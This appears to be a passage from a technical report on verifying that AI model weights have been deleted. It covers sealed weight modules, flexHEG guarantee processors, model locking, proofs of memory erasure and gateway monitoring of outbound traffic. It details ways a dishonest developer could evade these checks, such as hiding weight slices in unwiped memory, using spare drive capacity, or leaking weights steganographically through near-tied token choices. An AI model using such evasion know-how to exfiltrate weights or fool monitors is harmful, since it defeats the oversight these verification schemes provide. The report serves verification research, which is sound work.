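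The main claimed benefit is simplicity. A TEE relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system or drivers. Gekker and colleagues think such a device might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU. They also suggest that SWMs could support international agreements. SWMs would appeal to a verifier because it could count them. If 1,000 modules replaced the 1,000 serving machines in the running example, withdrawing the model would mean collecting all the modules.

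However, an SWM only runs finished models. Like attested release, it does not cover copies that the developer made before loading the first module. Gekker and colleagues also leave open who should create, hold and replace the keys. They think SWMs may need a different arrangement from TEEs, where the chip maker does this by default. If the developer kept the key to the encrypted weights, it could decrypt its own copy on any machine.

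The interface is the least developed part. Decades of research support the claim that an HSM's signatures don't reveal its key, but nobody has done comparable work on an AI model's answers. One proposed defence is to return less detail, in case a flaw lets an attacker hide weights in the module's output. If the module returned a two-byte probability for each of 100,000 possible next tokens, it would send out 200 kilobytes per token, and at 1,000 tokens a second 1 TB could leave in 83 minutes. If it returned only the chosen token, which carries about two bytes of information, 1 TB would take about 16 years.

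Making a model's answers less detailed does not prevent distillation. Hiding the model's reasoning or adding noise would make its answers less useful for training another model, but Gekker and colleagues call the problem unsolved for many uses.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) puts a small supervisor, now usually called the guarantee processor, next to each AI chip. In the original proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), both sit in a sealed enclosure, and all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. The processor's design would be public so that governments that distrust each other could all inspect it.

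The enclosure takes in data, instructions and signed rule updates. It outputs encrypted data, which only chosen recipients can read, and signed statements about what the chip did. For example, the processor could certify that a model with a certain hash took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else. It could also encrypt weights so that only certain other flexHEG chips can run them.

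Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a cluster of these chips would exchange data:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its recipients, either in a local table or by asking an outside body for permission.
3. Each processor creates a random session key and sends it to its approved recipients, encrypted with their public keys.
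4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the traffic.

Someone who taps a cable gets only ciphertext. If the outside body approves each connection, it also has a record of every chip that could have received part of the weights, so a verifier knows which chips to check. But each chip uses the same session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read everything its senders transmit to any chip.

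No single party would hold the controlling key. A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if a set number of agreed parties, such as five of nine, had signed them. To stop an owner from ignoring updates, the chip could also need a new licence every three months or so, and each licence would work only with a stated version of the rules or a newer one.

### Model locking

Of the many rules this kind of hardware could enforce, model locking is the most relevant to deletion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a secure processor encrypts each piece of the weights before it leaves the chip, from the start of training. Researchers can still train and test the model, but an outside body, such as a national regulator or a treaty organisation, holds the decryption key and must approve any release or transfer.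 Several parties could also share the key.

Model locking can protect weights from the start of training, whereas most other methods fail because the developer had readable weights before the protection began. If every chip in the training run locked its output, the 90 daily checkpoints and the four stored copies in the example would never have been readable outside the chips. The developer could still train the model again on unlocked chips, but that would take another full run, and a verifier with a good inventory of chips might well notice.

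Destroying the outside body's key would not be enough to eliminate the model, because the training chips must have their own working key to decrypt checkpoints and resume after a crash. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking does not stop the developer from misusing the model inside the company. To confirm that the model was gone, a verifier would also need evidence that every chip had erased its key and its working memory.

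### Which kind of seal a verifier needs

These designs are only as good as their enclosures. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, distinguish several kinds of protection:

- **Tamper resistance** makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not for all of them.
- **Tamper evidence** does not prevent an attack, but lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that one has happened.
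- **Tamper response** makes the device act when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could defeat.

A verifier needs tamper evidence to learn that someone broke into a device and may have taken the weights. It needs that evidence from every device, a much stricter requirement than for limits on training. If a developer had to open 100 of 1,000 enclosures to gain anything, a verifier who inspected 30 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that had been opened. But as with the serving machines, opening one may be enough to copy the weights, and a sample would probably miss it.

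Remote checks could close this gap. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any device that stops sending it. If the device signs the signal with a key that it erases when somebody breaks the seal, the verifier can check all 1,000 devices without visiting them.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can tie the key to the seal. The device measures irregularities in its enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a wire mesh in the wall, and calculates its key from them. Cutting the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. Unlike a sensor, a PUF needs no battery while the power is off. However, calculating the key may take seconds, so a running device would also need faster sensors.

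Tamper evidence can miss an attacker who reads secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions without touching the seal. A broken seal also reveals a theft too late, because nobody can recall stolen weights. Preventing the theft requires a tamper response that works faster than the attacker, and enough tamper resistance to give it time. Stopping a state that doesn't mind being caught also requires both, since evidence alone will not deter it.

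In 2025 only four devices had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for this kind of hardware. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, though the cost per device isn't publicly known. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments should accept tamper evidence as the standard, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, because absolute protection is unrealistic. This is reasonable for training limits, which a developer can break only by misusing many chips. It is less convincing for weights, because someone can steal a copy of a model without removing the original, whereas nuclear inspectors can find that uranium is missing from a store.

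### Maturity, time and cost

| Design | Stated maturity | Stated timeline | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWM | Proposal | 18 months to 4 years for tamper resistance against states; full module several years away | No price; target of less than 10% loss of speed |
| flexHEG | Early prototypes without full security | 2–4 years if easy to fit to existing hardware; 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips | $10 million to $100 million for development |
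| Model locking | Needs changes to chips | 1–5 years | None given |

The longer flexHEG estimate combines one to four years to change the leading chip designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier work. Ansari cites a similar estimate for related hardware of up to four years of development and another four before it is widespread. Researchers at MIRI gave the range for model locking. If any of these projects had started in earnest at the end of 2026, a treaty probably could not have relied on it before about 2030.

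The effect on speed is also uncertain. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption alone would take about 3 percent of an NVIDIA H100's computing power for the fast links between chips, and about 11 percent for all traffic to and from memory. They guess that developers would normally tolerate an overhead of 1 or 2 percent, or 5 percent if regulations required it. Dedicated encryption circuits would take this load off the main chip, but someone would have to add them. The 2024 project aimed to build a demonstration unit for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements.

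### Building, fitting and repairing it

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, and most are in the United States or allied countries. The hardware is easier to introduce because only a few firms have to agree. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking as chip manufacturing becomes less concentrated. But the same concentration gives governments outside these countries a reason to distrust the hardware, as it does with TEEs.

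Public designs help only if the finished chips match them. Petrie and Aarne propose scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. They also suggest putting three guarantee processors from different makers in each enclosure and following the majority when they disagree. Someone could still divert AI chips before the factory seals them in with a supervisor. To prevent this, a maker could pair each AI chip with its supervisor so that the chip does not work without it.

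Adding the protection to existing chips would save years. One option is to replace the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and often encrypts it. But a part that a technician can add is usually easier to remove. A card that handles only network traffic also has to read the chip's memory over connections that a skilled attacker might fake. Firmware updates would be faster still but would depend on the protections already in the chip.

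Maintenance is a harder problem, because AI chips fail often and a seal that technicians can open offers weak protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in each enclosure, so that it keeps working after a few failures. False alarms are expensive if the response is to destroy the chip. With one false alarm per device every ten years, 1,000 devices would produce about two a week. The developer would want a backup of the weights to survive these losses, but an unencrypted backup would undo the protection. The developer would therefore have to keep only encrypted copies outside the protected hardware, and spread the key over enough devices that no likely series of accidents could erase them all.

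### The power of the update key

As with an HSM's firmware, whoever can change the rules can also remove them. Five of nine signers could approve a version that exports readable weights, or stop a company's work by withholding licences. O'Gara and colleagues mention the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

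Petrie and colleagues propose letting owners return their chips to a permanent, minimal set of rules, such as a cap on the number of connected chips, so that the signers cannot impose whatever they like. For a locked model, these rules would also have to keep the weights encrypted, or an owner could unlock them by reverting the chip. The designers could also build in a permanent ban on certain updates, including any that would export weights. But if someone found a flaw in the permanent rules, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation.

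A secret update would be hard to rule out. A signature proves that the parties approved an update, but Petrie and Aarne point out that showing they never signed another one would probably require evidence from every device that holds a signing key. A developer could ask that no update be valid without its signature. That would protect its weights from the other signers, but also let it block the update that retires its model.

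## Proving that a machine's memory has been wiped

All 1,000 serving machines in the running example held readable weights, and few data centres have hardware that could have kept those weights sealed in. When the developer withdraws the model, it can overwrite everything the machines store and prove this to the verifier. The proof depends on the size of the memory, not on a chip maker's signature, because a machine with 2 TB of storage that holds 2 TB of the verifier's data has no room for anything else.

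### Filling the memory

Perito and Tsudik devised the method for small sensors that malware may have infected (*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, 2010). The simplest version has three steps.

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device can store, and sends them.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory, including its old software.
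3. The device reads the bits back to the verifier, which compares them with what it sent.

A small program in read-only memory does the receiving and sending, so the device can still work after it has erased everything else.

The data must be random because the device could compress anything with a pattern. If the verifier sent 2 TB of zeros, a cheating device could store an instruction to reproduce them in a few bytes and keep the weights. Random data have no shorter description. If the memory holds n bits and the device reserves y of them, the remaining n − y bits can be in only 2^(n−y) states. The verifier chooses among 2^n possible fills, so the device can represent at most one fill in 2^y. Saving even 100 bits would work about once in 10^30 attempts, however much computing power the device has. The verifier needs a source of randomness that the developer can't predict, because a developer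 that knew the starting value of the verifier's random number generator could store that value and regenerate the data on request.

Sending everything back doubles the traffic. A hash of the data would be much shorter, but an ordinary hash is not secure because the device could update it as the data arrive and discard each piece. Perito and Tsudik instead use a message authentication code (MAC), a digest that depends on a secret key as well as the data. The last 128 or more bits of the random stream serve as the key K, and the device returns MAC_K of everything before them. The device receives K only at the end, so it must store the rest until then.

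A verifier can also encrypt the software that the machine will need next and use the ciphertext as the random data that fills its memory. After the machine passes the check, the verifier sends the decryption key, and the machine decrypts the software without a second download.

### Checking a sample

Computing a digest of the whole memory takes time, so the verifier may ask for only k randomly chosen blocks. As in the random-block check on encrypted weights, a cheating machine that is missing a fraction f of the blocks passes with probability (1 − f)^k.

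A machine with 2 TB of memory that kept the whole 1 TB model would lack half the fill, and would pass 20 probes less than once in a million attempts. Smaller thefts need more probes:

| Missing share f | 100 probes | 1,000 probes | 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 38,000 | negligible | negligible |
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | negligible |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |

Perito and Tsudik describe a verifier that checks 512 of a sensor's 5,120 blocks. They report a 99.94 percent chance of catching a device that is missing 1 percent of the blocks, but their formula gives about 99.4 percent.

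For the full digest on a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data by radio took about 59 seconds, and computing the fastest of three MACs took another 28 seconds.

### Help from another machine

The argument so far depends on the device communicating only with the verifier. If it can reach a helper with spare memory, the helper can store the fill and supply the answers while the device keeps the weights. For wireless sensors, Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming all other radio traffic during the test. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. In a data centre, an inspector could unplug every cable except the verifier's. This is more dependable than jamming, but it is slow for 1,000 machines, and the inspector might miss a hidden connection.

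In Perito and Tsudik's version for many devices, the verifier broadcasts one random stream to all of them, which greatly reduces the data it has to send, and sends each device its own key. If the devices shared a key, a cheating device could listen to an honest device's reply and repeat it. This works for sensors that stay silent except when answering, but two servers with a fast private network could still cheat by each storing half of the stream. In a data centre, each machine should get different random data.

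A verifier can time a device's responses instead of isolating it from outside helpers. Trujillo-Rasua proposed that the verifier assume only that any helper is some minimum distance away, and proved that, under standard assumptions, no protocol can succeed without some such minimum. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed protocols based on this assumption and calculated a limit on a cheat's chance of success. After the device's memory is filled, the verifier runs a series of rounds, each time asking for one block chosen at random and accepting the answer only if it is correct and arrives within a set time. The helper may have unlimited memory and computing power and may prepare the device before every round, but the device can't consult it during a round because a message there and back would take too long.

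The proof has to allow for a cheater who stores partial information about many blocks instead of dropping whole ones. For a random fill, this allowance roughly means replacing f in the formula with f − 1/w, where w is the block size in bits. With 32-byte blocks, a machine missing 1 percent of the fill is treated as missing about 0.6 percent. Its chance of passing 1,000 probes could then be as high as 1 in 450, instead of 1 in 23,000. Larger blocks or more probes bring that chance back down.

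The time limit matters more in a data centre than in a field of sensors. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a 1-millisecond limit on the round trip excludes any helper more than 150 km away. It doesn't exclude a machine in the next rack, which can answer in microseconds. A verifier therefore needs either a much tighter limit or a test that covers all the neighbouring machines at once.

### Growing the fill from a seed

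To wipe the running example's 1,000 machines with random data, the verifier would have to send 32 TB to each. In later protocols, the verifier sends only a short random seed, from which each machine calculates the data that fills its memory. But a cheating developer could store the seed, keep the weights, and calculate only the blocks the verifier asks for.

To prevent this, the protocols make each block depend on many others. The machine works through a graph, a set of numbered points joined by one-way links, and gives each point n a label:

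L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pⱼ))

The seed determines the hash function H, p₁ to pⱼ are the points with links into n, and ‖ joins pieces of data. A cheating machine that has thrown a label away must recalculate it, along with any missing labels it depends on. Bursuc and colleagues use depth-robust graphs, which still contain a long chain of dependencies after losing a large share of their points, so the recalculation takes longer than the time limit. Their graph also lets the machine write each label over data it no longer needs, so calculating the labels takes little extra memory.

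Earlier versions also shortened the message but had other drawbacks. A 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs needs computation that grows with the square of the memory size. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) reduced this to slightly faster than linear growth, but its security is weaker and it can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tests seven protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, with a laptop as the verifier, connected over Bluetooth. The table gives the best total times for six of the protocols on two of the chips. The timed protocols ran for 71 rounds, which proves that the device has erased 90 percent of the memory, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes.

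| Protocol | Data sent | Computing grows with | Resists a distant helper | Share erased | 2 KB, slower chip | 8 KB, faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Whole memory | Memory | No; informal proof | All | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | Short seed | Memory squared | No | All | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Short seed | Slightly more than memory | No | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
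| Bursuc and colleagues, random fill | Whole memory, plus rounds | Memory | Yes | 90% | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | Short seed, plus rounds | Slightly more than memory | Yes | 90% | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | Short seed, plus rounds | Memory | Yes | 90% | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol was fastest on every chip. Sending all the data needed to fill the memory was quick on the slower chip, which had a simple Bluetooth module and computed hashes slowly. On the faster chip, which had a hashing circuit but a more complex Bluetooth system, sending data took most of the time.

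These results don't carry over directly to AI servers, because 2 TB is 250 million times as much memory as 8 KB. The computation in the 2011 protocol grows with the square of memory size, so an amount that is harmless at 8 KB would increase by a factor of about 6 × 10^16. The rounds, however, would be much faster. Gil-Pons and colleagues consider the hundreds of rounds needed to prove 99 percent erasure inefficient over Bluetooth, but at 1 millisecond each, 10,000 rounds would take 10 seconds.

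### Wiping an AI cluster

Amodo Design, a firm that works on checking AI workloads, has tried to scale the method up. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the firm's blog, describes a design based on Bursuc and colleagues' graphs and reports tests on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. In the post, "memory" means anything that stores data, from GPU memory to disks.

Generating the fill turned out to take a lot of computation. A cheating machine could recalculate the first labels in a graph almost instantly, so the machine must discard these easy labels and store only the hard ones. To fill 130 GiB (about 140 GB) from a single graph, it would have to calculate 2,084 times as many labels as it stored. At 40.9 million hashes a second, that would take more than 61 hours. The firm originally left part of this requirement out of its time estimates and later corrected them.

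The solution is to divide the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph, and work on many at once. Each graph must still be deep enough that a cheat can't recalculate a missing label in time. samdorey deliberately allows a cheat a generous 1 millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes. The graph for main memory therefore requires at least 65,536 hashes to recover a missing label, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds. That margin is small if a suspected developer might have installed faster chips. Doubling the required number of hashes would add only about 13 percent to the total hashing, because the hashing per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size.

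The design uses different hash functions for main memory and GPU memory, each chosen to run fast on the corresponding processor. This makes it harder for the GPU to recalculate labels missing from main memory, or for the CPU to recalculate labels missing from GPU memory.

For a compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, one of the server units in a rack, the time scales up to an estimated 43 minutes without disks. Disks are the larger obstacle. The firm tested a 1 TB solid-state drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB a second. A GB200 tray with 15 TB of disks could take over 24 hours. Writing to several drives in parallel might cut this time, but the firm has not yet tested that.

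All the memory must be full at the same time. If the verifier wiped one disk and then the next, the developer could move the weights to whichever disk was not being tested. The developer could also move them to neighbouring machines, so the whole cluster has to stop work together. Each wipe takes 24 hours, which is very disruptive for a company serving customers, but much less so for one that is shutting the model down anyway.

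### The running example

Suppose each of the 1,000 serving machines has 2 TB of memory and 30 TB of disk, and the verifier can send random data to each at 12.5 GB a second, the speed of a 100-gigabit link. The best possible times are:

- memory: 2,000 GB ÷ 12.5 GB/s = 160 seconds
- disks: 30,000 GB ÷ 12.5 GB/s = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes

For a single machine, this is much faster than Amodo Design's method of calculating the fill on the device. But wiping all 1,000 at once would take 12.5 TB of fresh random data every second, so the verifier would probably need its own generators close to the racks. With only one such link, wiping the whole fleet would take about 30 days, and the machines wiped on the first day could hold weights again long before the last one was finished.

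The 40-minute figure also assumes that the disks can keep up. If the 30 TB were spread over eight drives, each would have to sustain about 1.6 GB a second. At the average speed that samdorey measured, processing all eight drives in parallel would take about six hours, and processing them one at a time would take about 50 hours.

### The memory nobody can wipe

A machine cannot overwrite the program that is doing the overwriting. It also needs some working memory, and an AI server needs drivers for its GPUs and network cards. Suppose this comes to 0.1 percent of the 2 TB. That is only 2 GB on each machine, but across the fleet it adds up:

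1,000 machines × 2 GB = 2 TB

The developer could split the 1 TB model into 1 GB slices and hide one in the unwiped part of each machine's memory, leaving another 1 GB there for the software. Every machine would pass the test, and more probes would not help, because the verifier never filled that part of the memory and so has no data there to check. After the test, the machines could send their slices to one another and reassemble the model.

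Amodo Design hopes to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on each system, but has not yet shown this on a GPU server. A fleet of 1,000 machines with 1 GiB unwiped on each could still hold 1.07 TB. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with 2 GB of memory, the firm wiped more than 1,900 MB, leaving roughly 100 MB. If servers could match that, the fleet would have about 100 GB unwiped. The whole model would no longer fit, but a copy compressed to 63 GB would. To rule out that copy too, the verifier would have to leave less than 63 MB unwiped on each machine.

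Running the wipe twice, with the program in a different place each time, doesn't solve the problem, because a hidden slice can move along with the program. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the working memory in the digest, since its contents should depend only on the verifier's data, so the verifier can predict them. The drivers could be included too, but programs compress well, unlike random data, and researchers have defeated some earlier checks on sensors by compressing the legitimate software to make room for their own. The verifier can make this harder by supplying the smallest possible operating system and drivers. It could also monitor the network after the wipe for slices being transferred.

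### What a pass proves

Passing the test is strong evidence that a machine's declared storage was full of the verifier's data at the time, and so held nothing else except what fits in the unwiped remainder. The evidence applies only to that machine, and the verifier does not need to trust the software that ran on it.

The verifier must know how much storage the machine has. Perito and Tsudik assume that the cheat can change the software but not the hardware, and point out that no software test can succeed otherwise. A developer that owns its servers can add a memory module or a disk that doesn't appear in the machine's own inventory. Even an ordinary solid-state drive contains more flash memory than it reports, to replace worn cells. If the spare capacity is 7 percent, a machine with 30 TB of disk has about 2.1 TB that the verifier's data never reach, enough for the whole model. Using it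 would require altering the drives' firmware, which is difficult but probably feasible for a large developer. Inspectors would have to open some machines, and may prefer to watch the drives being shredded. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design lists wiping them as an unsolved problem.

These protocols also don't rule out a laboratory recovering traces of the old data. Gil-Pons and colleagues explain that the protocols are meant to remove malware, which only requires overwriting it. A treaty partner would therefore still want the drives sanitized to a stricter standard.

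A machine that passes could load the model again a minute later if a copy survived elsewhere. One response is to keep the memory occupied. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) stored 60 GB of random data in the memory of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and, at random times, requested a hash that required reading it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the server's main memory. Loading a language model too large to fit beside the data caused a similar delay. The test would make a retired GPU hard to use for a large model, but a common version of the H100 has 80 GB, and the 20 GB left on each of four such cards could together hold the compressed copy. Monfared and colleagues present the delay as an indicator, not a proof, and have not measured how often it gives a wrong result. Another GPU of the same model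 could also answer instead.

Wiping the machines, like destroying a key, does not erase a copy on an unplugged disk, so all 1,000 could pass the check without any cheating while the developer still had the model.

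## Checking that no copy left the site

Proof that the declared machines are empty isn't enough to show that no usable copy remains, so the verifier also needs evidence about where the weights have been since training began.

### The perimeter argument

A verifier can't search the whole world for a copy, but it may be able to watch one boundary. The boundary surrounds the perimeter, the declared set of machines and storage media that may hold the weights. The argument has four premises:

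1. The weights came into existence inside the perimeter.
2. The verifier knows every machine and storage device inside it.
3. No readable copy crossed the boundary between the first day of training and the wipe.
4. The developer has wiped or destroyed every device inside, in front of the verifier.

If all four premises are true, no copy is left. An inventory supports the second premise and the wiping protocols support the fourth, but the third is the hardest to support.

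In the running example, the perimeter would have to include the training cluster and its storage, the model repository, the second office, the cloud backup and the 1,000 serving machines. The cloud provider would also have to accept the verifier's equipment. An agreement could simplify this by confining readable weights to a few named sites. Researchers from the second office would then travel to one of those sites, and the cloud backup would be stored only in encrypted form, with a key that never left an HSM. These limits would increase the developer's risk of losing the model in an accident.

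A perimeter can also be smaller than a building. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya suggests perimeters around groups of a few hundred AI chips for machines that only answer questions. Training needs a larger perimeter, perhaps around the whole cluster, because the chips exchange so much data that monitoring the links between them would be expensive.

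### Why the record has to start with training

At the start of a training run the weights are random numbers, so there is nothing to steal. A verifier that arrives later has to rely on the developer's own logs, which a dishonest developer can falsify to hide transfers. Examining the machines doesn't help, since copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

The remedy is to give the verifier a hash of the traffic as it passes. If the verifier holds a hash of everything that left on 3 March, the developer can't later substitute different data for that day. The verifier can wait years before asking to see the data, but nobody can produce a trustworthy hash of unrecorded traffic. Even a 15-minute gap could be long enough to send out the whole model. This method therefore can't show that no copy left if nobody monitored the model's training, which is probably the case for every frontier model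 now in service.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A network tap copies the signal on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep evidence of trades, and Cankaya cites a deployment of 60 such devices at the Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, adapt the idea to a developer and a verifier that distrust each other. They propose a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world:

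1. Traffic from outside arrives encrypted. The data centre decrypts it and passes it through the gateway, and answers leave by the same route.
2. Inside the gateway, a device called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, then sends the packets on at fixed times.
3. A processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
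4. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. The developer also keeps the traffic itself.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and re-runs the computation that supposedly produced them.

The developer fails the challenge if the data are missing or don't match. It can't know which hashes the verifier will pick, so it has to keep all the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs working at full speed would produce a record of up to 1,260 petabytes a year. They estimate that the hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

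The number of challenges needed rises with the amount of honest traffic sent alongside the stolen data. The sampling formula from the memory wipes applies here too, with f as the share of records that are false. If each of the 1,000 serving machines in the example produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each token takes about 200 bytes to package, the machines would together send out 200 MB a second, or about 17 TB a day. If the 1 TB model were sent in bulk on one day, nearly 6 percent of that day's traffic would be false, and 100 challenges would very probably find some of it. The compressed 63 GB copy would be about 0.4 percent of the traffic, and 1,000 challenges would catch it about 97 percent of the time. The 100,000-GPU cluster sends 200 times as much traffic, so catching the compressed copy there with 95 percent probability would take around 160,000 challenges a day.

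Hashes can also reveal packet contents to the verifier. If each hash covered one packet with a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or computing each hash over many packets.

### Whom each side has to trust

No processor in the gateway needs the trust of both sides:

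| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters, which copy a light signal | Both | Each side can inspect them, since they contain no electronics |
| Processor that computes the hashes | Verifier | The developer gets a copy of every hash through a splitter and recomputes it |
| Device that re-times the hashes, so that their timing carries no message | Developer | The verifier compares the hashes that went in with those that came out |
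| Random numbers for the warden | Both | Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two |

Both sides still have to trust the guards, cameras and inspections that make the gateway the only way out. They must also trust the facility that re-runs the computations. In the system overview, Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of computers for this facility, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The facility would release a result only when all the sets produce the same output.

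This facility needs the weights to re-run the model, so if it is used to verify deletion, it belongs inside the perimeter and the developer has to wipe it too. The verifier must finish its checks before the wipe, because afterwards nobody can re-run the model to explain an earlier answer.

When the paper appeared in June 2026, the gateway was still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues said it needed to be tested and attacked by security specialists. Other engineers have built wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second, but the team's own software simulation reached only about 39 megabits a second. The team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Unsolved problems in the overview include how to install and power the taps securely, and how to raise an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress.

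### Small leaks through the gateway

Network protocols leave many details to the sender, and each can carry a message. If a customer's machine chooses between two port numbers for every connection, it sends one bit each time. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 MB a day. The warden closes this channel by replacing each port number with a random one. The developer could also encode data in the order and timing of packets, so the warden sends them in a fixed order on a fixed schedule.

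The developer can also leak data by pretending that a machine has failed partway through an answer, and this channel is harder to close. The point at which an answer of up to 8,000 tokens stops can carry about 13 bits. At Meta's published failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day, so the channel could carry roughly 1,200 bits a day without looking unusual. Leaking the 1 TB model this way would take millions of years, but leaking a 32-byte key would take about five hours, so a secret of that size needs an HSM.

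### Answers that carry hidden data

A service has to send out answers, and ordinary-looking answers can carry a hidden message, a technique called steganography. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one partly at random. Someone who controls the server can instead pick tokens that encode a message. For example, where "big" and "large" are both plausible, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1.

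The defence relies on the fact that software calculates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same prompt, model and seed should always give the same answer. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose logging the seeds and re-running a random sample of answers on a trusted server. This takes less computation than generating the answers did, because the server can check every position in a finished text in a single pass. On the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector cut the hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum. For a 1 TB model on a service that sends about 1 TB a day, a theft would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

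The hidden channel doesn't close completely, because honest re-runs rarely match perfectly. As in replayed training runs, GPUs may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, the change in rounding can alter which one is chosen. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports mismatches in 0.4 to 1.75 percent of honest tokens on four models. A thief can hide data in the choice between nearly tied tokens.

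Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full speed would leak 5 MB a second, or 1 TB in under three days. The 1,000 machines in the running example produce a million tokens a second, so they would leak 12.5 kB a second. Leaking the full model would take them about two and a half years, but leaking the compressed copy would take only 58 days.

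Pooling evidence from many responses helps limit false alarms. The monitor built by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every response, increasing it if the response contains mismatches that rounding seldom explains and decreasing it slightly if not. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest server to at most 1 percent, provided that the prompts, model and software stay as they were during calibration. The detector from Rinberg and colleagues, when set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, did so on nearly every honest stream.

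The new monitor caught thieves who didn't know the seeds after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. Thieves who knew the seeds, as a suspected developer would, could restrict themselves to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B the monitor always caught them when they leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught them within 250 responses, even at 0.03 bits. At 0.03 bits per token, the machines in the example would need more than eight years to leak the full model and a little over six months to leak the compressed one. They would send billions of responses in that time, and it is unclear whether monitoring more than the 250 responses in the test would expose the leak.

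Rinberg and colleagues assume that the company is honest and an intruder controls the server. When the developer is the suspect, the verifier has to control the logs, choose the samples and help choose the seeds. Otherwise the developer could try seeds until an answer happened to encode the bits it wanted to send out, and every re-run would still match.

### Re-running a model exactly

If re-runs matched to the last bit, there would be no rounding errors to hide behind. In June 2026, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reported that they usually can. Ordinary software on NVIDIA GPUs gave identical results every time, as long as five things stayed the same:

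- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the software splits the model across GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together, at each step

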